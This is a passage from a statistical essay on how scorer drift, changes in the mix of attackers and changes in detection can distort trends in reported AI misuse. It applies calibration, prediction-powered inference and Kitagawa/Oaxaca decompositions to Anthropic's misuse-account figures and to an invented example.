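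*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in real data. It compared two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so an analyst who saw only that interval would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

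Comparing two half-years can mislead in the same way as comparing two models. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group and treating a clear difference as a warning. That check alone would not reveal the problem in the invented example, where J rises only from 0.525 to 0.565 because the loss in specificity offsets most of the gain in sensitivity. Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes sensitivity and specificity as separate figures, and a company comparing two periods should publish both for each period.

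### What has to stay the same

Expert labels are expensive, so analysts often label cases from one period and extend the results to other periods. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that every such method carries something over from the labelled period and assumes it has not changed.

One option is to assume stable class-conditional scores, meaning that the score distribution for serious accounts doesn't change between periods, and neither does the one for minor accounts. For a yes-or-no scorer, this means constant sensitivity and specificity, which is the assumption behind reusing a Rogan–Gladen correction.

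The alternative is to assume that the calibration curve, which gives the proportion of accounts at each score that are truly serious, stays the same over time. If 70% of early accounts with a score of 55 were serious, the analyst assumes that 70% of late accounts with that score are serious. The analyst multiplies the number of late accounts at each score by the proportion from the curve, then adds the results to estimate the total number of serious late accounts.

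In the invented example, 78% of the accounts that the early scorer rated medium or higher were serious, as were 21% of those it rated low. Applying these proportions to the late half gives an estimate of

$$0.561 \times 0.776 + 0.439 \times 0.211 \approx 0.53.$$

| Method | Early share | Late share | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Raw scores | 33.5% | 56.1% | 22.6 points |
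| Early calibration curve | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Early sensitivity and specificity | 40% | 83% | 43 points |

The calibration curve shrinks the apparent change. With these numbers, its estimate always falls between 21% and 78%, regardless of the late scores. Assuming stable class-conditional scores instead enlarges the change by dividing it by J, which can produce impossible estimates. For example, an observed share of 70% would have given an estimate of 110%. Both estimates in the table are wrong because the scorer changed and neither assumption held.

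When the scorer stays the same, the better assumption depends on whether the category causes the evidence or the reverse. Class-conditional scores tend to be stable when the true category produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. An epidemic increases the number of sick people without changing how sick people score on a test. Assuming a stable calibration curve is better when the evidence determines the category, as when the words of a comment lead readers to find it toxic. Even then, the curve can shift if the mix of evidence behind a score changes. Suppose a crude request for ransomware and a long log of break-in attempts both score 50, but experts consider only the log serious. If such logs become more common, a score of 50 will more often mean a serious account.

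Misuse accounts fit either description, depending on what "serious" means. If a serious account is one run by a capable criminal, his plans shape his requests, which in turn shape the score. It would then be reasonable to assume stable class-conditional scores, as long as new criminals behave like earlier ones. If a serious account is one whose record would alarm experts, the label depends on the record. Anthropic designed its score to measure how concerning a case is, so assuming a stable calibration curve seems somewhat better, provided that the scorer has not changed.

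Wu and Resnick ran simulations to measure the error that results from making the wrong assumption. In one, the true share tripled from 20% to 60%, but wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 24%. In another, the true share rose from 31% to 33%, but wrongly assuming stable class-conditional scores gave an estimate of 98%. With strong classifiers and a true share of 60%, the same two mistakes gave estimates of 53% and 63%. A more accurate classifier is therefore the best protection for an analyst who doesn't know which assumption is right.

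### The Perspective API in May 2022

Wu and Resnick also describe a real trend that spanned a change of scorer. They wanted to know how the share of toxic comments on news stories changed over 2022 on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They used the Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

They collected comments on 15,564 news links, roughly 4,300 to 5,600 comments per platform per day. For each link, they took the same number of comments from every platform so that a controversial story could not make one platform look more toxic. For calibration, five crowdworkers judged whether each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021 was toxic, and the majority judgment became the label.

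In May 2022 the Perspective API changed, and many comments began to get much lower scores. Wu and Resnick then treated the old and new versions as separate classifiers. They still had the labelled comments from 2021, so they could fit a calibration curve for each version, much as a company can run a new scorer on its anchor cases.

They estimated the weekly share in three ways, and the methods told different stories:

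- **Raw scores.** Adding up the scores as if they were probabilities gave shares that were far too high all year on all three platforms, with a sharp drop in May.
- **Stable class-conditional scores.** These estimates also fell sharply in May, and they exaggerated other movements in the scores.
- **A stable calibration curve.** These estimates hardly reacted to the change, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter.

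Wu and Resnick concluded that the calibration curve suited the task better, because toxicity is unlikely to have dropped on three platforms in the same week that the scoring changed. In late 2022, Twitter looked less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. Sampling error was small by comparison, since each week had tens of thousands of comments. Publishing only one method's results, with their narrow margins of error, would have hidden the larger uncertainty that came from the choice of assumption.

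The estimates stayed smooth through May, which is good evidence that the calibration method handled the change of version. This is weaker evidence about the rest of the year, because all the human labels came from August 2021. If commenters had adopted new insults that the classifier did not recognise, the data would not have shown it. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to see which properties were stable. They also suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree.

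They also warn against reducing a score to a yes or no before correcting it, because an item just over the line is less likely to be a true positive than one far above it. The same applies to risk tiers, so a company that has scores from 0 to 100 should calibrate those first and then calculate the share of serious accounts.

### Labelling a random sample in each period

A company can avoid both stability assumptions by having experts label some accounts from every period. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a simple way to combine such labels with a large number of automatic scores. The company scores all its accounts, and experts label a random subset from each half. For each labelled account, the error is +1 if the scorer raised a false alarm, −1 if it missed a serious account, and 0 if it was right. The company then subtracts the average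 error from the observed share:

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{observed share} - \text{average error in the labelled subset}.$$

In the invented example, the scorer's average error is −6.5 percentage points in the early half and +16.1 in the late half, subject to sampling error. Subtracting these errors gives corrected shares of 33.5 + 6.5 = 40% and 56.1 − 16.1 = 40%. The method is valid however the scorer works and whether or not it has changed, but the experts must label randomly chosen accounts, including ones that the scorer rated low.

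The price is a wider margin of error. The variance of the individual errors is about 0.211 in the early half and 0.215 in the late half. With 100 labels in each half, the 95% margin on the change is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.211}{100} + \frac{0.215}{100}} \approx 0.13,$$

or about 13 points. This calculation treats the scored accounts as so numerous that only the labels add uncertainty, but the margin is still about 13 points with 416 accounts in each half.

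That is enough to test a 22.6-point rise. If nothing had really changed, the company could rule out a rise that large about 93% of the time. But it would miss a real rise of 8 points about three times out of four. To shrink the margin to 5 points, it would need about 650 labels in each half. Anthropic's study has only 832 accounts in total, so for that precision experts might as well grade them all. At an hour per account, this would take one person about 20 weeks.

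In this example, the scorer narrows the margin of error on the change surprisingly little. The table shows that margin for different ways of using the same 100 labels per half.

| Method | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone, ignoring the scorer | 14 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from each half's labels | 21 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 13 points |
| PPI++ | 11 points |

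PPI++ refines prediction-powered inference by giving the scores less weight when they predict the labels poorly. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can do worse than labels alone if the predictions are bad enough. Improving the scorer would help more than refining the formula. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both halves, ordinary prediction-powered inference would have a margin of about 7 points.

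Recent studies of AI judges reach similar conclusions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference when the labels are a random sample of the cases in question. They also tested both methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per comparison) as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is close to useless, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. In some comparisons, the intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

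Lee and colleagues asked when correcting an AI judge's results is better than using the human labels alone. For a Rogan–Gladen correction, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because its calibration can remain valid when the true share changes. The average error that prediction-powered inference subtracts depends on the true share. If that share rose to 60% and the company kept its early scorer, the average error would move from −6.5 to −16 points because there would be more serious accounts to miss. If the company kept subtracting −6.5, it would report 50.5% instead of 60%. Prediction-powered inference therefore requires new labels in every period, while Rogan–Gladen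 can reuse old ones only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Collecting new labels is safer for a company that suspects its scorer has changed.

Companies already do this on a far larger scale. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, by Facebook researchers (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021), describes a system that recalibrates classifiers with recent human labels, about 1,000 a day for most types of rule-breaking. A long window smooths away sudden rises, but a short one contains too few labels, so the researchers used a window of at most 30 days.

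Having experts label mostly the hardest cases can give a misuse team a misleading picture of its scorer's accuracy. In Crayton, the scorer's F1 was 0.669 on a sample that deliberately favoured difficult answers, against 0.916 on the balanced one. Difficult cases are useful for finding faults in a scorer, but a company can't use them to correct a share without reweighting. Even perfect labels correct only the share among the accounts in the data and provide no information about attackers who were never caught.

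### When the experts drift too

Subtracting the scorer's error could just replace it with error from the experts. If experts labelled the early accounts in September and the late ones in March, their standards could have changed in between, and the corrected trend would include that change.

Evidence from medicine gives reason to worry that classification standards change over time. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence on whether to stop calling some growths cancer, describes a 2005 study by Albertsen in which a specialist re-read American prostate biopsies from 1990–1992 about a decade later. Of 454 that had originally received a Gleason score of 6 (a grade of how abnormal the cells look), the specialist gave 171 a different score. Part of the disagreement may be between individual pathologists rather than between decades, but both would affect a comparison of the two periods'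 original diagnoses.

The remedy is to have the same experts grade both halves in one shuffled pile with the dates hidden. *Spinal radiographic progression over 2 years in ankylosing spondylitis patients* used this method to compare people taking a newer drug with patients from an earlier study. Two trained readers rescored all the X-rays from both groups as one pool, without knowing which group an image came from or in what order a patient's images were taken.

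With this design, experts who believe that AI is making attackers more dangerous can't let that belief raise the late grades, because they don't know which misuse accounts are late. Whatever standard they have that week also applies to both halves, so a harsh panel doesn't create a rise. If the panel has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both halves, it will report a real 10-point rise as 8 points, and it won't report a rise if there was none.

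Mixing the halves also protects against a shift in the experts' standards, because people's standards depend on how often they come across what they are looking for. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that rare targets usually make observers more reluctant to say yes, but that some experiments have found the opposite. If experts graded the early accounts and then a pile of late ones in which serious cases were more common, their threshold could move either way. In a shuffled pile, the same threshold applies to both halves. The effect may be modest here in any case, because serious accounts make up 40% of the example, whereas targets in cancer screening and airport security turn up well under 1% of the time (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

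Blinding is hard to do completely because a record may mention the version of Claude, a recently discovered software flaw or a news event, any of which reveals its date. The company can remove these clues where they don't affect the grade, then ask the experts to guess which half each account came from. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and expectations could be influencing the grades again.

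Experts also grade with today's knowledge. A technique that seemed exotic in the early half may look routine a year later, so a panel may judge early attackers less dangerous than they were at the time. To measure a trend, the company needs one standard for both halves, but the result depends on which standard it picks. If it can afford a second panel, it could give those experts a written standard based on what defenders knew in the early half and check whether the corrected rise stays about the same.

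## Changes in the mix of attackers

Rescoring old cases and using expert labels address scoring errors, but the share of accounts scored medium or higher can rise even when every score is right. After the invented company with 400 accounts in each half scores both halves with its late scorer, it still has to explain a 13.5-point rise in that share, from 42.5% to 56.0%. Suppose that some of its accounts use an agentic coding tool and the rest use only the chat window.

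| | Early accounts | Medium or higher | Late accounts | Medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding tool | 200 | 110 (55%) | 320 | 196 (61.25%) |
| Chat only | 200 | 60 (30%) | 80 | 28 (35%) |
| All | 400 | 170 (42.5%) | 400 | 224 (56.0%) |

Agentic users rose from 50% to 80% of the accounts. If agentic users had kept their early rate of 55% and other users their early rate of 30%, this shift alone would have raised the overall share to 50%, without any attacker becoming more dangerous.

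### Launches and access rules

A new product can change the mix of attackers within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May, about two months into the year that Guru and colleagues studied. The first people to misuse a coding tool are probably comfortable with code, and later ones may be less so.

*Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) describes a parallel case from research on how the file-sharing service Napster affected spending on recorded music, using American surveys from 1996 to 2002. Early internet users tended to be younger, richer and better educated than those who followed. Average spending among internet users would have fallen even without Napster as less keen buyers of music came online, so a study that ignored this change would attribute too much of the decline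 to Napster.

Access rules also change who can misuse a model. In September 2025, around the time the late half began, Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 it was also using a Cyber Verification Program to handle some requests that both attackers and defenders make, so that security professionals could keep using its models. If a programme like this removes ambiguous cases from the set of banned accounts, the remaining accounts will look worse on average. Guru and colleagues don't say when the programme launched, so it may have come too late to affect their 832 accounts.

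### The Kitagawa decomposition

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two rates into a part due to differences in the make-up of the populations and a part due to differences in the rates within each group. Demographers use it to work out, for example, how much of the gap between two countries' death rates is due to one having more old people. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formulas.

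Let $w$ be a group's proportion of the accounts and $r$ its medium-or-higher rate. The overall share is the sum of $w \times r$ over the groups. For any one group, the change in that product is

$$w_L r_L - w_E r_E = (w_L - w_E)\,\frac{r_L + r_E}{2} + \frac{w_L + w_E}{2}\,(r_L - r_E),$$

where $E$ and $L$ stand for the early and late halves. (Multiplying out the right side gives four cross terms, which cancel.) Adding up the first term over all groups gives the mix component, and adding up the second gives the change within groups. For the invented company,

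$$\text{mix} = 0.30 \times 58.125 - 0.30 \times 32.5 \approx 7.7 \text{ points},$$

$$\text{within groups} = 0.65 \times 6.25 + 0.35 \times 5 \approx 5.8 \text{ points}.$$

Together with the 9.0 points of scoring drift, this accounts for the whole rise.

| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Scoring drift | 9.0 |
| Shift towards agentic tools | 7.7 |
| Change within each group of users | 5.8 |
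| Total | 22.5 |

The last component, the 5.8-point change within groups, is the closest to what most readers take the headline to mean but also the least certain. With 400 accounts in each half, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 3 for the mix component. The 5.8 points could therefore be chance, though the 13.5-point total probably isn't. The company would need about 600 accounts in each half to barely distinguish a within-group change of that size from zero.

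### The same split as a regression

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version of the idea, and researchers have since used it mostly to study pay gaps. The analyst fits a separate line to each half. With $A = 1$ for agentic users and $A = 0$ for chat users, the predicted chance of a medium-or-higher score is $0.30 + 0.25A$ in the early half and $0.35 + 0.2625A$ in the late half. The rise then splits into

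$$\underbrace{0.30 \times 0.256}_{\text{more agentic users}} + \underbrace{0.05 + 0.65 \times 0.0125}_{\text{changed intercept and slope}} \approx 0.077 + 0.058.$$

These are the same 7.7 and 5.8 points. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that the two methods give the same results when the outcome is yes or no, every explanatory variable is categorical, and the analyst fits the lines by ordinary least squares. The regression can also handle outcomes such as the full score from 0 to 100, and explanatory variables such as the age of the account, but the analyst must assume that the relationships are linear.

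Economists call the mix component "explained" and the rest "unexplained". The unexplained part is the change within groups, but it also includes the effects of everything the analyst did not measure, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes of its own analysis of ethnic and gender gaps in Britain. If the late chat users were more often professional criminals, and the company had not recorded that, the effect would be counted in the 5.8 points.

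A characteristic can strongly predict scores and still contribute nothing to the rise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty. Race may strongly predict whether an American is poor, yet explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the country's racial make-up has hardly changed. Similarly, skilled attackers could score far above amateurs in both halves, but the mix of skill would explain none of the rise if their share of all attackers stayed the same.

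### The order of the steps

Kitagawa's formula calculates the effect of the mix using the average of the early and late rates, but using either set alone is just as legitimate. With the early rates, the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the change in rates for 6.0. With the late rates, the mix accounts for about 7.9 and the change in rates for 5.6. The choice makes little difference here because the gap between agentic and chat users was about 25 points in both halves.

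The choice of which period's rates to hold constant can greatly change the estimated effect of the mix. Suppose the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 40% to 60% among agentic users and fell from 45% to 40% among chat users, while agentic users grew from 50% to 80% of the total. The overall share would rise from 42.5% to 56.0%. At the early rates, the shift towards agentic tools would have lowered the share by 1.5 points, because agentic users were then the safer group. At the late rates, the same shift would have raised it by 6 points. Kitagawa's average of the two is 2.25 points, which describes neither case well. *Childlessness in Twentieth-Century Spain*, which splits differences between generations of women in this way, lists three conventions for choosing the rates and the composition to hold constant. A company should report the effect of the mix at both the early and the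 late rates, and if the two results differ in sign, it shouldn't report a single figure.

The scorer, the mix and the rates within groups can change in six different orders, and the order affects the contribution attributed to each. Drift is 9.0 points when the scorer changes first, but crossed re-scoring gave 8.0 when it changed last. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) describes a remedy that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. The method is based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among the players. It avoids an arbitrary choice of order, but the average can still hide that a factor's contribution is positive in some orders and negative in others.

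### How finely to cut the groups

The split also depends on what counts as a group. Say the company looks more closely at its agentic users and finds that some use the tool to work inside networks they have already entered, while the rest use it to build malware.

| | Early accounts | Late accounts | Medium or higher in both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic, inside a network | 40 | 144 | 75% |
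| Agentic, building malware | 160 | 176 | 50% |

The 200 and 320 accounts and their scores are the same as before. But the rate within each subgroup is now constant, so the rise among agentic users from 55% to 61.25% counts as a change in the mix. With three groups instead of two, the mix accounts for 11.75 of the 13.5 points, and change within groups accounts for 1.75.

If an analyst divides accounts into groups so narrow that every account in a group has the same score, no rise is left within the groups, and all of it comes from changes in mix by definition. The analyst should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, based on the question being studied.

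Small datasets limit the number of traits that can define groups. Five yes-or-no traits make 32 groups. In the invented dataset, that leaves an average of about 12 accounts per group in each half, and some groups would be empty in one half.

### Reweighting the early accounts

John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux proposed a more flexible method in 1996, in a study of American wage inequality. It gives each early account a weight so that the early half as a whole resembles the late half in its mix. The company pools the accounts from both halves, fits a model that predicts from an account's characteristics $x$ which half it belongs to, and calculates

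$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{P(\text{late} \mid x)\,/\,P(\text{early} \mid x)}{P(\text{late})\,/\,P(\text{early})}.$$

In the invented dataset with two groups, 320 of the 520 agentic accounts are late and 200 are early, so each early agentic account gets a weight of 320/200 = 1.6. Each early chat account gets 80/200 = 0.4. The weighted early share is

$$\frac{1.6 \times 110 + 0.4 \times 60}{400} = 50\%.$$

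The mix therefore explains 7.5 points, the same result as Kitagawa's method gives at the early rates. Reweighting has the advantage that the same weights work for any other statistic. The company could compare the reweighted median and quartiles with the late ones to see how far the scores moved, as well as how many crossed the cut-off. Fortin and colleagues recommend reweighting for a simple two-part split because it needs only one model and does not assume that scores follow a straight line.

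It does need two other assumptions. The first, which economists call ignorability, is that accounts with the same measured traits have the same distribution of unmeasured traits in both halves. The second, overlap, is that every kind of account in the late half also exists in the early half. Fortin and colleagues note that many of the information-technology jobs of 2000 did not exist in 1980, so no worker from 1980 can represent the people who held them. Attackers who had an AI agent run most of a break-in may pose the same problem for misuse data.

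Having very few early accounts of some type is nearly as bad as having none. If 4 early accounts and 60 late ones had connected hacking tools to an agent, each of the 4 would get a weight of 15. Changing one of their ratings from low to medium would then move the reweighted early share by almost 4 points. Even in the simple example with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the 400 early accounts give about as much precision as 294 equally weighted ones.

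### Following groups when individuals disappear

Angus Deaton suggested in 1985 that researchers without a panel, meaning data that track the same people over time, could follow groups of similar people instead. They average each group in each period and treat the averages as repeated observations of one unit. Verbeek (2007), in *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections*, explains that researchers must define the groups by traits that don't change over time and that the data record for everyone, such as year of birth. An attacker's first language might qualify if investigators can identify it reliably, but the tool an attacker uses doesn't, because an attacker can switch tools.

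The method works for surveys because a group such as men born between 1950 and 1954 has mostly the same members five years later. But anyone can join or leave the group of Russian-speaking attackers who use Claude, so its members in the early half and the late half may be largely different people. A change in the group's average could then come from newcomers, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

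The groups also have to be large. The studies that Verbeek lists averaged from 80 to more than 1,000 people per group in each period, and Verbeek cites later work by Paul Devereux suggesting that 2,000 or more may be necessary. If the invented company divided its accounts into eight equal groups, each would have 50 accounts per half, and the margin of error on a group's change would be about 20 points. Deaton developed a correction for the bias that such noisy averages cause, but it doesn't make up for having so few accounts.

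The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's work on opinion surveys suggests a simpler split, between change from people changing their minds and change from younger generations replacing older ones. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* describes the two extremes. If people settle their views early in life, each generation's average stays flat and the overall average moves only as generations come and go. If people keep updating their views, the averages move within generations too. Firebaugh's regression version predicts opinion from survey year and birth year. The survey-year coefficient times the years elapsed estimates the change within generations, and the birth-year coefficient times the change in average birth year estimates the effect of replacement.

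A company could use the date when an account opened in place of the year of birth. Suppose 150 of the 400 late accounts opened before midyear and 48% of them scored medium or higher, while 250 opened later and 60.8% did. All the early accounts opened before midyear, so

$$13.5 = \underbrace{(48 - 42.5)}_{\text{change within older accounts}} + \underbrace{0.625 \times (60.8 - 48)}_{\text{replacement by newer accounts}} = 5.5 + 8.0.$$

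Banning changes which attackers remain, so the 5.5 points cannot be read as individual attackers becoming more dangerous. *Revisiting within cohort compositional change to understand mortality inequalities* shows that even the make-up of a generation changes, in its case by education and divorce in the United States and Finland, partly because death and migration remove some kinds of people faster than others. Banning removes accounts far faster, so the older accounts in the late half are an unusual group that the company had not yet caught. The 8.0 points are also ambiguous, since a new account may belong to a returning attacker.

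### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences tries to isolate the effect of one event. If the company gave an agentic tool to paying customers at midyear but not to free users, it could take the rise in the medium-or-higher share among banned paying accounts and subtract the rise among banned free accounts. The difference would be the tool's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

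With a repeated cross-section, the usual estimators also assume that the mix within each group stays the same. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) shows that several popular estimators that adjust for people's characteristics are generally biased when this assumption fails, and proposes one that does not need it. Sant'Anna and Xu work out the size of the bias for a widely used method, which averages the effect over treated accounts from both periods even though only those from the later period had the tool.

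Suppose the tool raises the medium-or-higher rate by 20 points for skilled attackers and by 5 for amateurs, and skilled attackers go from 20% to 60% of paying accounts. The average effect on the late accounts is 14 points. The standard method also includes the early accounts, which had a larger share of amateurs, and gives 11 points. If the tool had the same effect on everyone, the change in mix would not cause this gap.

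Sant'Anna and Xu propose calculating the estimate both ways and testing whether the two differ by more than chance. They tried this on a study of bribery after South Africa and Mozambique cut tariffs in 2008, and found no sign that a changing mix had distorted the result. The invented company would learn little from this test. If it had 200 accounts in each of the four cells (paying and free, early and late), the margin of error on the effect would be about 14 points, so a bias of 3 points would be almost impossible to detect.

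A more basic problem is that the method requires a group of people who did not get the tool, and no such group exists when a company releases a stronger model to everyone on the same day.

### When the mix is the danger

A hospital's security team has no reason to subtract the 7.7 points. If attackers have moved from asking a chatbot for advice to having an agent run commands, the hospital faces more dangerous attackers, even though each type of user is about as dangerous as before. For the hospital, the relevant figure from the invented dataset is closer to 13.5 than to 5.8.

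Someone who wants to know whether attackers with a given tool have become more dangerous should remove the shift and look at the 5.8 points. A company deciding whether its coding tool needs stricter safeguards will care most about the 7.7 points themselves, but it can't assume that the tool caused them. At least three different stories would produce the same number:

- Chat users switched to the agentic tool and could do more with it.
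- Skilled criminals who had never used the company's models arrived and chose the agentic tool, while amateurs left.
- Agentic users scored higher partly because the scoring rules give points for the interface.

In the first story the 7.7 points are uplift, in the second they mostly reflect a change in the mix of attackers, and in the third some of them result from the rules. Fortin and colleagues warn that a decomposition measures contributions "in an accounting sense" and may not reveal the mechanism.

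Guru and colleagues describe something close to the first two stories at once. In the later half, they saw more specialised attackers building tools for break-ins, and also more attackers of low or medium skill using Claude during live operations. Requests for help listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while malware and other capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. They conclude that attackers are shifting towards riskier activities "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled". That may be right, but the same percentages could also appear if different people were active in each half. Either way, the shift in activity is a real danger unless it was produced by changes in detection or record-keeping. Who the attackers were matters only for the claim that the same sort of attacker is doing more.

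### Adjusting for something AI has changed

Comparing attackers of equal skill can mislead, because AI can change how skilled an attacker looks. With a better model, an amateur's record may be full of competent work, which would raise the grade Claude gives them for technical sophistication.

In a hypothetical example, the same 400 attackers appear in both halves of the year and are scored without error each time. In the first half, 100 look skilled, and 80 of those score medium or higher. The other 300 look like amateurs, and 60 of those score medium or higher. At midyear a better model arrives and helps 150 of the amateurs, who now look skilled. The number of those 150 who score medium or higher doubles from 45 to 90. The other 250 attackers look and score the same as before.

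| Apparent skill | Early half | Late half |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 of 100 (80%) | 170 of 250 (68%) |
| Amateur | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All | 140 of 400 (35%) | 185 of 400 (46%) |

The rate fell in both skill groups although no attacker became less dangerous. The 150 attackers who moved up to the skilled group were less dangerous than its original members and more dangerous than the remaining amateurs, so their move lowered both groups' averages. Kitagawa's method would attribute +22.1 points to the change in mix and −10.9 to changes within groups. AI caused the whole rise of about 11 points, but an analyst who adjusted for skill would report that more skilled attackers had arrived and that attackers had become less dangerous.

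Fortin and colleagues discuss the same problem in research on pay. Discrimination may affect which occupations women enter, so comparing men and women in the same occupation misses any discrimination that affects pay through occupation. They explain that when the cause under study has changed a control variable, adjusting for that variable leaves only part of the effect. Adjusting for attackers' choice of tools can create the same problem. If attackers took up agentic tools because the models had become good enough to run them, adjusting for that shift would remove part of AI's effect.

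It is safer to adjust for traits that attackers had before using AI, such as a record of earlier attacks under a known name. But few accounts are likely to have such a record, and those that do probably belong to the more notorious attackers.

### What the Claude Code figures rule out

Guru and colleagues found similar risk across interfaces, and 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. The text doesn't break that share down by half-year, but if the halves were equal in size, it could have risen by at most 40 points, from 60% to 100%. For that shift to explain the whole 22.6-point rise, the rate of medium-or-higher risk would have to be more than 56 points higher among Claude Code accounts than among the others, a gap that would almost certainly have been noticed.

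A small gap between the accounts that misused Claude Code and those that did not could have gone undetected. Only about 166 accounts did not misuse it, so comparing them with the other 666 has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Even with the largest possible shift in the mix of accounts, a 9-point gap would add less than 4 points to the rise.

If the yearly rates were exactly equal, a shift towards Claude Code would even have lowered the overall share slightly. Claude Code accounts would then come disproportionately from the late half, when scores were higher, so they must have scored lower than other accounts within each half to have the same yearly rate. For instance, if their share had gone from 70% to 90%, the other accounts would have been about 7.5 points riskier within each half, and the shift would have reduced the rise by 1.5 points. Interface is therefore a weak explanation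 for Anthropic's figures, unlike in the invented dataset.

Accounts restricted to chat get fewer interface points, so those with the same risk score as accounts with more access must have scored higher on other factors, perhaps clearer intent or worse consequences. Equal scores therefore don't show that the interface makes no difference to danger.

The figures also don't rule out changes in how attackers used Claude Code. In the espionage campaign that scored 100, the attackers ran it on a machine set up for hacking and connected it to penetration-testing tools, so that it could scan and break into systems itself. Someone who asked Claude Code to fix a bug in a password stealer would count as the same kind of user. The mix of skills, targets and countries could also have changed among the attackers using each interface.

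Guru and colleagues write that the growth in risk is concentrated among attackers who use AI for some of the most harmful activities. The first activity they list is moving between machines inside a network, but published figures show only 54 accounts doing this all year. Even if all 54 were among 416 late accounts and scored medium or higher, their arrival would explain at most about 9 of the 22.6 points, so most of the rise must have come from other accounts.

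Anthropic could settle the question of interface by publishing eight numbers: for each half, how many accounts misused Claude Code, how many did not, and how many in each group scored medium or higher. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only such group totals, so a company can publish what outsiders need without exposing any individual's data.

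## Changes in who gets caught

If the invented company's detection had improved more for serious accounts than for minor ones, that could explain the 5.8 points it found within its groups of users.

### The selection formula

Suppose the scoring is accurate. Let $N_s$ be the number of serious accounts that exist in some period, meaning those that deserve a rating of medium or higher, and $N_m$ the number of minor ones. Let $c_s$ and $c_m$ be the chances that an account of each kind enters the data, through a ban and a detailed enough record. The company can expect to record $N_s c_s$ serious accounts and $N_m c_m$ minor ones, so

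$$\text{observed odds} = \frac{N_s c_s}{N_m c_m} = \underbrace{\frac{N_s}{N_m}}_{\text{true odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{c_s}{c_m}}_{\text{catch ratio}}.$$

The odds are the number of serious accounts per minor account. A catch ratio of 2 means a serious account is twice as likely as a minor one to enter the data.

Anthropic's published share rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, which is about a 2.5-fold rise in the odds, from 0.504 to 1.278. If the catch ratio also rose 2.5-fold, that would explain the whole increase without any change among attackers. The table shows what other changes in the ratio would imply.

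| Late catch ratio compared with early | Late share if detection had not changed | Rise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 61.5% | 28.0 points |
| The same | 56.1% | 22.6 points |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% | 12.5 points |
| 2 times | 39.0% | 5.5 points |
| 2.54 times | 33.5% | None |

Whether a 2.5-fold rise is plausible depends on how many serious accounts Anthropic was missing at the start. If it already caught 40% of them, that share couldn't rise 2.54-fold, because it would exceed 100%. Better detection of serious accounts could then explain only part of the rise, and Anthropic would also have to catch or document fewer minor ones. That could happen if investigators dropped small cases to work on big ones.

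The number of accounts in each half would help tell these possibilities apart. If the attackers stayed the same and Anthropic only found more of the serious accounts, the 832 accounts would split into about 331 early and 501 late. If it only found fewer of the minor ones, the split would be about 521 early and 311 late.

The growth in requests for help inside networks could come from a new detector for that kind of work, so it isn't decisive evidence for Guru and colleagues' suggestion that detection doesn't explain everything. Anthropic writes that it used what it learned from each operation it disrupted from December 2025 onwards to strengthen its safeguards. Detectors built this way will tend to target the most notable attackers found so far, which should push the catch ratio up. The classifier changes that followed from the June study could raise the ratio again the following year.

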